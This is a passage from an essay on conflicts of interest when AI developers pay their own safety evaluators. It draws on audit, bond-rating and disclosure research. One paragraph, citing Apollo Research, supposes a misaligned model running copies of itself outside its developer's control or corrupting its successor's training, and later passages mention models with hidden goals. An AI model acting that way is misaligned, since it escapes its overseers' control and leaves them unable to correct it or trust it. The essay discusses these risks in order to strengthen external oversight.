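A mediator must also withdraw, whatever the parties want, if others might reasonably view her conflict as undermining the integrity of the process. Bak-Coleman quotes a similar test from METR's policy on its own staff. The evaluator writes down the full details of the conflict and asks whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading them. Most people who learned that the firm judging Claude's safety also earns money by installing Claude would probably trust its verdict less. The Forum published its open letter on the day of the Accenture announcement. Accenture does not appear to meet the signatories' condition that an evaluator have no other significant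 commercial business with the developer.

There is nevertheless a good case for the arrangement. Frontier evaluation needs many skilled people, and the specialist organisations are small. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, counts insufficient staff among the reasons why METR can't hold Anthropic to account. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources. Accenture has people, money and long experience of how businesses and governments use AI, and Anthropic expects it to use that experience in the testing. It also has many other clients, so it could lose the evaluation contract and carry on, whereas a small non-profit might have to close if its main funder left.

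Access may matter even more. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might run copies of itself outside the company's control or try to corrupt its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond when a model does something worrying. A fully independent evaluator who receives only the finished model will miss much of this, so a conflicted evaluator working inside the company may well find more.

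Anthropic could also say that it had no better option ready. If it had waited for governments or the industry to set up a common fund, its models would have kept improving without embedded evaluators. It has been open about the weakness of the present system and accepts that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Besides Accenture, it works with METR and SecureBio, and by October it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. If Faculty tested a model too leniently, one of the others might notice. Accenture also has a reputation to protect with clients who would not forgive it for recommending a dangerous product.

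Most of these points support hiring embedded evaluators quickly, but they give less support for hiring this one. The lack of a common fund explains why Anthropic has to pay an evaluator, but not why it should pay a company that sells Claude. Accenture has a stake in the result even if Anthropic never threatens to end the contract. If Faculty found a serious flaw and published it, the joint business group would immediately have to explain it to its customers. That is uncomfortably close to a contingent fee, even though the agreement doesn't include one.

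Accenture's ties to other developers don't cancel this out. A week before the Anthropic partnership, it announced a similar deal with OpenAI to train hundreds of thousands of its workers on ChatGPT Enterprise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). Having two suppliers makes Accenture less dependent on either, but it profits from both when its clients feel safe buying frontier AI. A finding that such models are hard to control would hurt all of that business. The evaluation agreement itself may also be valuable to Accenture, whose shares rose 7% in extended trading on the news, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). The rise suggests that investors saw the evaluator's role as good for the company, though a one-day price move is weak evidence about anyone's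 motives.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. This objection applies at least as well to a paid contractor.

Both cases have merit. The agreement will probably lead to more scrutiny of Anthropic's models than there would otherwise have been, which is a real gain, but it doesn't provide a neutral verdict. If Faculty reports that a model is dangerous, people should take the report very seriously, because both companies stand to lose from it. If Faculty reports that a model is safe, the finding deserves less weight until someone without a share in Claude's sales has checked it.

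### Four invented cases

Suppose a law makes every frontier developer pay a flat $3 million for each evaluation, whatever the evaluator reports. A regulator picks the evaluator, and the developer has no veto. The developer still supplies all the money, but the evaluator can't win more work by pleasing it. The regulator knows the terms and has accepted them on the public's behalf. The evaluator satisfies the mediators' rule, as long as she has no other business with the developer. Accenture might fail even here, because it would still be selling Claude no matter who picked it. The evaluator also now has the regulator to please, and she may hesitate to contradict it if it has already assured the country that the developer is safe.

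In the second case a rival developer pays. The evaluator now has the opposite incentive, to find faults, because her client profits from them. If she exaggerates the dangers, she can keep a useful model off the market and push customers towards the rival's model, which may be worse. The examined developer would surely refuse her if it could. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that AEF-1, the Forum's standard of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns them but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Under the mediators' rule, disclosing the rival's role wouldn't be enough. Her work could still be useful, though. If she publishes a way to make the model help with a cyberattack, and other testers get the same result, it no longer matters who paid her.

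The third evaluator takes no money from anyone in the industry, but the developer once fired her, and she has since promised on television to see it shut down. She isn't impartial, and the Model Standards don't let the parties waive that. Her position is different from that of an evaluator who believes frontier AI is very dangerous but has nothing against this particular developer. Developers have an obvious reason to call every critic hostile, so they shouldn't decide which evaluators are too biased to serve.

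In the last case, a government institute tests the models of its country's leading developer. The institute charges nothing and its staff own no shares, but the government wants the country to stay ahead of a foreign competitor, and its armed forces already depend on the developer's models. The federal Act covers this kind of tie because it lists official conflicts of interest as well as financial and personal ones. Normally a government could agree to a conflicted evaluator on the public's behalf, but here it would be excusing its own conflict, like a mediator consenting to hers. An independent legislature might be able to agree instead, but it couldn't speak for people in other countries, who may be just as exposed to the model. They would have better grounds for confidence if a second institute, from a country with no wish to see the developer succeed, ran the same tests and got the same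 results.

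## What payment by the examined party does to findings

A conflict of interest doesn't necessarily change what an evaluator reports. Researchers have looked for such changes in other industries where companies pay for their own examinations, mainly pollution control, bond rating and accounting. Their work points to three ways a fee can change a report.

The most familiar way payment can bias findings is through fear of losing the client. An evaluator who finds that a model helps people make weapons may soften her report because she wants next year's contract. She does this knowingly, so stronger penalties for dishonesty would probably make her more honest.

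A client can also get lenient reports without pressuring anyone, by choosing who writes them. Ten evaluators may all report what they believe, but some will need more evidence than others before they call a model dangerous. A developer that tries all ten and keeps the two most lenient will get mild reports, even though both evaluators are sincere. Companies selling debt do something similar when they show a planned deal to several rating agencies, collect preliminary opinions and then pick an agency. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, testified that this "rating shopping", together with the fees that issuers pay, deserved a large part of the blame for the agencies' failures, as WatersTechnology reported in *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*. Employers who use arbitration repeatedly may similarly learn which arbitrators suit them.

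A fee can bias an examiner without her noticing. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction" and argues that professionals are often unaware of how far their conflicts have compromised them. For example, an evaluator who sees an alarming test result might spend two days looking for a bug in the test, but accept a reassuring result without checking. Looking for bugs is good practice, so she has no reason to feel guilty, but because she looks only when the result is alarming, her errors will tend to favour the client.

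### When honest reporting pays

A short inequality describes the evaluator who fears losing a client. She has found a serious flaw, and can either report it or play it down. If she cares only about money, she will report it when

p × L > q × V

Here p is the chance that someone catches her if she plays down the flaw, and L is what she then loses, including other clients, her licence and any fine. The variable q is the extra chance that the client drops her if she reports the flaw, and V is the future profit she expects from that client.

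Suppose a client brings an evaluator $500,000 of profit a year and she expects four more years of work, worth $2 million in total. Reporting a flaw honestly raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, which costs her $600,000 on average. If she understates the flaw, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out and she loses $4 million, which costs her $200,000 on average. She is therefore $400,000 better off on average if she understates the flaw.

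| Terms of the work | Expected cost of a soft report (p × L) | Expected cost of an honest report (q × V) | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable contract, as above | 5% × $4m = $200,000 | 30% × $2m = $600,000 | Soft report |
| Flat fee, client still decides on renewal | $200,000 | $600,000 | Soft report |
| Rotation: she must leave after one more year | $200,000 | 30% × $0.5m = $150,000 | Honest report, narrowly |
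| Backchecks raise the chance of being caught to 20% | 20% × $4m = $800,000 | $600,000 | Honest report |
| An outsider assigns her, and the client can't drop her | $200,000 | 0 × $2m = 0 | Honest report |

A flat fee does not remove an evaluator's incentive to play down a flaw, because it covers only the current job. It avoids the extra incentive that a bonus for a clean report would create, but an evaluator who receives the same fee for every report can still worry about whether the developer will commission another.

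Rotation works by making the client worth less to the examiner. Its effect is weaker than the table suggests if the developer can hire her again later, or if other developers hear that she is lenient. Backchecks, in which someone else repeats her measurement, raise the chance of catching her in a flawed one. They help only if the second examiner can find the flaw and the first then faces consequences.

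Even in the last row, where the evaluator has a guaranteed fee and no fear of the client, she can save money by hardly testing the model, and the client could still bribe her. The inequality also assumes that she weighs her gains and losses, so it hardly applies to an evaluator who has convinced herself that the flaw is harmless.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of these ideas comes from western India, where in 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

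The court had anticipated problems, so it required auditors to renew their certificates every two years and barred them from auditing a factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports risked losing their certificates. But the board thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them, so auditors had little chance of being caught. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting readings they had not taken.

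In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment they ran with the board to try another system. It covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor. A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least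 accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Near the end, the colleges also backchecked factories under the old rules, which let the researchers see how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors also placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that keeps a factory out of trouble without looking implausibly low, while the backchecks found only 19% there.

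Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But auditors under the new rules still reported a suspiciously large share of particulate readings just under the limit (39%, against 14% in the backchecks).

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new rules, so the rules had not merely attracted better firms. A stricter comparison of each firm's readings with the backchecks gave a result in the same direction, but it was less certain because it used far fewer readings.

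Factories under the new rules then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules. In *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, describes this as a 28% cut in emissions. Almost all of the drop came from the dirtiest factories. These had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board rarely shut off power or threatened closure when a factory was slightly over the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when a factory exceeded it tenfold. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the average difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

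All these changes came as a package, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the factories had kept choosing their auditors and only the source of the money had changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that they had too few factories to test each part separately, and that some parts would probably fail alone. A central pool without random assignment would let factories keep shopping for lenient auditors, and extra pay without backchecks would be wasted.

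The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules had been falling through 2009, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the bonus seems to have made reports more accurate.

AI developers are in some ways harder to audit than textile factories. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. An evaluator's score on a fixed capability test can be rechecked in a somewhat similar way, but her opinion that a model has no hidden goals is much harder to check. She may also need months to learn how the developer works, which makes frequent reassignment expensive. Duflo and colleagues expected the same problem with financial auditors, who have to learn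 a client's books, and suggested longer assignments for them.

Gujarat's board made random assignment of auditors the rule across the state in 2015. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country also needs a pooled fund, so that companies no longer pay their auditors directly.

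### Bond ratings before and after the issuer paid

Credit ratings come closer to isolating the effect of payment. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and borrowers with better grades pay less interest. Investors used to buy these ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, borrowers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds.

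*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. A stronger economy can't easily explain the rise, since it should have lifted Moody's ratings of the same bonds as well. S&P's ratings also rose only where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect a large fee or because the bond was weak and the issuer badly wanted a better grade.

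The effect was modest. In a 2011 summary of the work, Jiang, Stanford and Xie put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category. That lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

An agency that works for the issuer may also learn more about it. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) uses this to explain the same rise in ratings. A company will show private information to an agency under contract, and if that information is favorable, a higher rating is more accurate. As evidence, the paper reports that once issuers were paying them, agencies predicted default more accurately and promptly, relative to agencies that investors paid. Evaluators who defend paid work inside AI developers make a similar argument about access.

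Default rates can help separate the two explanations. If clients get higher ratings because the agency knows more about them, they should default no more often than other companies with the same rating. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* tested this at Indian agencies, using companies that also bought other services, such as consulting, from the agency that rated them. Agencies rated these customers 0.3 notches higher than agencies without such business did, and the customers defaulted more often than other companies in the same rating category. Both effects grew with the amount the company spent on these services. This looks like bias from side business, of the kind Accenture has with Anthropic, rather than from the rating fee itself.

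More recent American evidence also suggests that rating agencies favour valuable clients. *Rating Agency Fees* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen, 2023) examines the fees that public bodies in Texas paid to have their bonds rated. Those that paid more than expected received better ratings, even after the researchers allowed for credit risk and the bond's complexity.

Some business loans carry an interest rate that rises automatically if the borrower's rating falls, so a downgrade immediately costs the agency's client money. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) examines about $900 billion of loans in which the rate depends on ratings alone. In the related paper *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) found that agencies were less likely and slower to downgrade these borrowers when doing so would raise the borrowers' costs. The effect was strongest for the agencies'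 most profitable clients, as the inequality predicts for clients with a high V. Legal settlements between the big agencies and the US government did not end the effect.

Who pays affects ratings, but having investors pay again would not guarantee accurate ones, because investors have interests of their own. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber paid credit ratings* (2024) reports evidence that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, has biased its ratings upwards to keep its subscribers, because a generous rating lets institutions buy riskier bonds with higher returns. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared Egan-Jones with two agencies that issuers pay, and found it less strict and less accurate than S&P but stricter than Fitch.

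### Auditors who believe their own reports

Everyone involved in Gujarat's old system seems to have known that the readings were unreliable. Most professionals don't knowingly report unreliable results, but a series of experiments suggests that they can favour a client even while trying to be fair.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms five difficult cases in which the accounting rules left room for judgment. They told half the auditors that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Everyone read the same facts. The auditors approved the company's accounting 29% of the time when they imagined working for the company and 21% when they imagined working for the investor.

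A single sentence about who had hired them changed some of the auditors' decisions, even though no money depended on their answers and they didn't have to face a client. They also had reasons to be careful, since the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction. The gap of eight percentage points was not huge, and when the auditors put their own figures on the accounts, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

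The next experiment tested whether people could set a client's interests aside when paid to do so. The researchers recruited 112 members of the public, many of them young, and put them in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, each with their own adviser. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated what the company was really worth. The clients never saw this estimate, and advisers earned extra money if it was close to the $14 million value set by a panel of professors.

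Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Both groups knew that their role had affected their estimates but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

Some advisers had received a flat fee, some had received a share of the client's gains, and some could get more work if the client was pleased. The type of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates, and advisers on a flat fee also favoured their clients. The experiment had only 56 advisers across six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment. In a third experiment, every adviser got a flat fee and the bias persisted, though advisers who never met their clients may have been somewhat less biased.

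Unlike an evaluator, a buyer's adviser is supposed to take a side, so these gaps may not be the same size in AI evaluation. But the results cast doubt on the idea that a flat fee will make an evaluator impartial. They also cast doubt on heavy penalties because, as Moore and colleagues point out, people can't be deterred from a bias they don't know they have.

Gujarat's auditors became more honest as soon as the rules changed, partly because many of their false readings were probably deliberate, and deliberate dishonesty responds to incentives. The new rules also stopped factories from hiring and paying their own auditors. That should reduce unconscious bias as well, which is a reason to prefer outside assignment of auditors over larger fines.

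### Studies that found no effect of fees

The best evidence that payment does not bias findings also comes from accounting. An auditor who doubts that a company can survive the coming year must say so in a "going-concern opinion". Companies hate these warnings because they can frighten lenders and shareholders. If fees corrupt auditors, those who earn the most from a company should be the least willing to issue them.

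DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that auditors who sold a company more consulting and other non-audit services were no less likely to issue a warning. Audit fees and total fees made no difference either, and the result held up under several alternative analyses. In *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, a study of financially stressed manufacturers, higher audit fees were associated with more warnings, perhaps because troubled companies take more work to audit. Non-audit fees were again not linked to warnings.

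Other measures give more cause for concern. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Non-Audit Services and Earnings Quality* examined fees that American companies disclosed in early 2001. Companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to meet or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts, and made larger accounting adjustments of a kind managers can use to reach a target. They were no more likely to meet other profit benchmarks, so this evidence is mixed too. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* notes that studies finding no link between these fees and audit quality may have used measures too weak to detect one.

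These studies also compare auditors who earn more from a client with auditors who earn less, and in all of them the audited company pays. They are good evidence that a bigger fee doesn't make auditors hide a looming bankruptcy, but they can't show how auditors would behave if someone else paid them.

### When reputation keeps an examiner honest

The usual explanation for the missing effect is that a big accounting firm has more to lose from a scandal than from an angry client. If it stays silent about a company that goes bankrupt six months later, investors will notice and some will sue, so both p and L in the inequality are large.

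Reputation can have some value even in a corrupt market. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) ranked 17 audit firms by accuracy, all hired by factories in Gujarat under the old rules. Most reported too little pollution, the worst by about one and a half standard deviations, but a few were accurate. These honest firms had survived and seemed to earn more. A firm three quarters of the way up the ranking earned about 12% more per audit than one a quarter of the way up, although with so few firms this could be chance. Factories that used the more accurate firm also faced about 22% fewer costly penalties.

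The researchers' best guess is that cleaner factories hired strict auditors to prove to the board that they were clean. This is encouraging for AI, because a developer with a safe model should also want an evaluator whom people believe. But in Gujarat, hiring a strict auditor worked only for a minority of factories, and it required an audience that could tell good auditors from bad. The board inspected about 80% of the factories itself each year, and its head said it knew which auditors were good.

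Reputation should work best as a check on examiners when people quickly discover their mistakes and can trace them to the examiner responsible, and when examiners have enough other clients to survive offending one. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

AI evaluators have few possible clients, so losing one hurts them far more than it would an accounting firm with thousands. Skilled evaluators are also scarce, which gives them some bargaining power. Duflo and colleagues accept that examiners in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but add that, judging by recent American history, this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

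Hidden errors are the larger difficulty. Suppose an evaluator reports that each of ten new models has a 1% chance of causing a disaster within a year, when the true figure is 5%. If she were right, there would be a 90% chance of no disaster. Even though she is wrong, there is still a 60% chance of no disaster, so her record will probably look perfect and nobody will learn that she understated the danger fivefold. If a disaster does happen, she may lose her reputation, but too late to help the people who relied on her.

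Some mistakes surface quickly. If an evaluator declares a model's safeguards sound and outsiders break them within days, everyone can see that the evaluator missed something. Concern for their reputation should give evaluators a fairly strong incentive to do this kind of red-teaming well. That incentive should be much weaker for judgments that a model has no hidden goals, or that the developer uses it safely inside the company, especially when the developer has redacted the evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could check the first one's findings, but so far developers choose both.

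## What disclosure does to the adviser and to the person advised

As long as developers choose and pay their own evaluators, disclosure is the easiest remedy. Nobody has to give up a contract, and an evaluator only has to add a line about her fee to the report.

That line could have several effects. Readers might trust the report less. Someone with the power to refuse the evaluator might do so, as a party to a mediation can refuse a mediator. An evaluator might avoid the conflict by turning down a fee that she would be embarrassed to admit. The line could also give grounds for punishment, because it is easier to penalise an evaluator for a false statement about her income than for saying nothing.

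Any of these can work while the others fail. If an evaluator turns down a fee because she would have to disclose it, the rule has worked even if nobody would have read the notice. She can lose her licence for a false declaration years after it deceived every reader. Psychologists have mostly studied discounting, and their results are discouraging.

### The coin-jar experiment

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students act as either estimators or advisers. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title gives the full figures. Estimators had to guess the value of the coins in each of six jars, but saw each jar for only about ten seconds, from about three feet away. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that its value lay between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested figure for an estimator to read. The experimenter shuffled the advice each time so that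 estimators didn't know whose they were getting.

Estimators earned more for accuracy, up to $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value. Some advisers were paid on the same terms. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the estimator overshot, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. Half of the estimators with conflicted advisers were not told about the conflict. The other half saw a note in large bold type, directly under the advice, saying that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator guessed. Every adviser also made a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they wrote.

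| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Exaggeration above the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error, against the true value | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's error, against unconflicted advisers' valuation | $3.41 | $4.52 | $6.20 |

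Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators seem to have become warier, since the gap between the advice and their own guesses grew by about $2.50, but the advice rose by $4. They made larger errors and earned less ($1.25 a round, against $1.59 when they didn't know about the conflict). Advisers earned more ($1.86, against $1.50). Both changes in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

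Even unconflicted advisers undervalued the jars of coins, which were worth $18.16 on average, so an adviser who exaggerated sometimes came closer to the true value by accident. This is why the undisclosed conflict seems harmless to estimators in the fourth row of the table. Cain therefore also measured errors against the average private estimate of unconflicted advisers. On that measure, the conflict increased estimators' errors, and disclosing it increased them further.

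A later experiment used a task that people were better at. In it, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, with the same adviser throughout. Conflicted advisers in the disclosure group had to write out the warning by hand. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

Sah has since repeated the house-price experiment. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the replication as successful. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose, but Sah found little or no evidence that the people they advised guessed higher, guessed less accurately or discounted the advice more. She found that disclosure left them financially worse off only when she combined her data with the original results. The effect on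 advisers is therefore better established than the harm to the people they advise.

Advisers in these experiments had little reputation to lose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy added reputations to the coin-jar task and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The clients in their market relied on the advice themselves, but AI evaluators compete for work from the company they examine, so competition could instead encourage bias in that company's favor.

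### Why the advice gets worse

One explanation is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser inflates her advice because she expects the recipient to discount it. Suppose she wants an estimator to guess $20. She may write $20 if she expects him to trust her, but $24 if she thinks a warning will make him subtract $4.

Loewenstein and colleagues admit that this isn't fully logical, since an unscrupulous adviser would have exaggerated as much as she could from the start. The evidence for it is also mixed. In one study in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased, because an extreme figure would have made their exaggeration obvious.

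The evidence is stronger for moral licensing, where doing something decent makes people feel freer to do something less decent afterwards. An adviser feels less guilty about misleading someone once she has disclosed her conflict of interest to him. In another of these studies, people judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came before it.

Disclosure could affect an AI evaluator even if she doesn't mean to mislead anyone. If she is wondering whether to spend another week on a worrying result, she may find it slightly easier to stop when she has already disclosed on page one who pays her.

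Readers also discount advice too little. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some were told that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up, and others that the person wanted to push it down. Others read that the figure was random, or got a vague warning, like those in financial documents, that its source might have wanted to sway them. The suggested figures pulled the students' answers strongly towards them, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

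Most people also think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, so they may see no need to discount an expert who seems honest. On this basis, *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that experiments in which disclosure worked well made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. The accountants who approved more of a company's figures when they imagined working for it were probably sincere, so a reader looking for dishonesty would have seen no reason to discount their judgment.

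### The pressure to follow advice that people distrust

Disclosure can make people trust advice less and yet follow it more. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed this in *The Burden of Disclosure* with strangers recruited in public places, mostly in Pittsburgh. One person in each pair chose between two lotteries, and the other recommended one. One lottery was clearly better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. But conflicted advisers won a prize only if the chooser picked the worse one. Choosers could see all the prizes, so they didn't need the adviser's knowledge.

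When the adviser recommended the worse lottery, 53% of choosers took it if they didn't know about the conflict of interest, and 81% took it if the adviser disclosed it. Those told of the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about turning her down. The researchers call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure works like a request for a favour. Disclosure still increased compliance when the top prize was raised to $50, from 36% to 82%.

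*Insinuation Anxiety*, by the same three researchers, describes another source of pressure, the fear that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation of bias. They found this fear whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and whether the conflict was big or small.

Several changes weakened the pressure to comply:

| Change to the procedure | Took the worse lottery after the adviser disclosed in person | Took it after the change |
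|---|---|---|
| An outside source discloses, and the chooser keeps quiet about it | 84% | 52% |
| An outside source discloses, and the adviser knows | 92% | 72% |
| An outside source discloses, and the adviser doesn't know | 92% | 47% |
| The chooser can reconsider once the adviser has left | 88% | 50% |

Some of the effect remained in private. When choosers made their only decision after the adviser had left, 59% took the worse lottery with disclosure, compared with 15% without it.

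This pressure should matter little to most people who read a safety report. They owe the evaluator no favours, and she will never know whether they believed her. It could matter more to officials and journalists who meet the same few evaluators month after month, and to evaluators who review each other's work. An evaluator who tells a colleague that he rejects her report implies that the fee biased her.

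Another reason to have someone else make the disclosure is that advisers may play down their own conflicts. Rodwin (2024), in *Clinician Conflicts of Interest at the Cleveland Clinic*, argues that doctors who think their ties to industry are harmless will play them down when they explain them to patients. The clinic's suggested wording for medical records includes an assurance that the company's payments did not influence the doctor's choice of product. Rodwin points out that whether they did is what the patient needs to find out. An AI evaluator who discloses a developer's fee and adds that it had no effect on her findings is playing down her conflict in the same way.

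### Advisers who can turn the conflict down

The conflicted advisers discussed so far had no choice about their conflicts, but real advisers often do, and disclosure looks much better when they do. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when rules requiring disclosure of health and safety information help, it is usually because the people who have to disclose change what they do.

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested this with a grid of 900 dots, some of them filled in. Advisers knew how many were filled. The people they advised saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing within ten of the right number. In the first experiment, every adviser had a conflict of interest, because they earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Disclosure again made the advice more biased, as advisers overstated the number by 29 dots on average when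 the conflict was hidden and by 92 when they had to disclose it.

Next, advisers could choose how to earn their money: $5 if the guess was accurate, or $10 if it was at least 100 too high. When nobody would find out, 63% took the conflicted terms, compared with 33% when they had to disclose their choice. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

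In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict when there was no disclosure, 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was voluntary. In the voluntary version, advisees learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, so silence looked suspicious. Voluntary disclosure in AI evaluation would need something similar, such as a standard form with a visibly blank space for funding, because readers may not notice that a report lacks a funding statement.

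The advisers who refused the conflict in the second experiment also gave up very little, earning about $1.50 less on average than those who accepted it. But an evaluator who refuses a developer's money may lose most of her income. Disclosure is more likely to make her drop a side contract or sell some shares than turn down the fee that keeps her in business.

Disclosure didn't make advice significantly more biased when advisers had chosen the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that moral licensing is strongest in people who can tell themselves the conflict was unavoidable. AI evaluators choose their clients, which should weaken the licensing effect, but many can also say, with some truth, that nobody else was offering to pay for the work.

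### Professionals and their duties

Most of the advisers in these experiments were ordinary people paid a few dollars to play the role, and professionals may react differently. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, studied both groups and found that disclosure could make advice more or less biased, depending on what people thought was normal in the setting.

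Members of the public who played financial advisers tended to give more biased advice when they had to disclose a conflict of interest, apparently because they expected financial advisers to look after themselves. When they played medical advisers, disclosure tended to make their advice less biased. Disclosure also typically reduced bias among real financial and medical advisers, who usually work under professional norms of putting clients first. In an interview with Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Sah said that much of the earlier research had used non-experts.

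This is the best reason to think that the coin-jar results exaggerate the danger for AI evaluators, who are specialists and mostly care about safety. But "clients first" is a dangerous motto for an evaluator. A doctor's client is the patient who relies on her advice, whereas an evaluator's client is the developer, and it is other people who rely on her findings. Writing a disclosure should help if it reminds the evaluator of her duty to the public, but it could do harm if it reminds her to give good service to the company that hired her. A written code such as AEF-1 could make clear whom she serves, but evaluators have had such codes for a much shorter time than doctors.

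### What readers do with a published disclosure

People usually read a safety report alone, with time to think, and some of them are experts, so the closest comparison is with readers of research papers. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024) surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans, and estimated that a conflict of interest reduces trust in an economics paper's conclusions by 30% on average. Non-financial conflicts can also reduce trust. An ideological conflict, such as a finding that suits the author's political party, reduced it by 17%, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where some of the researchers work.

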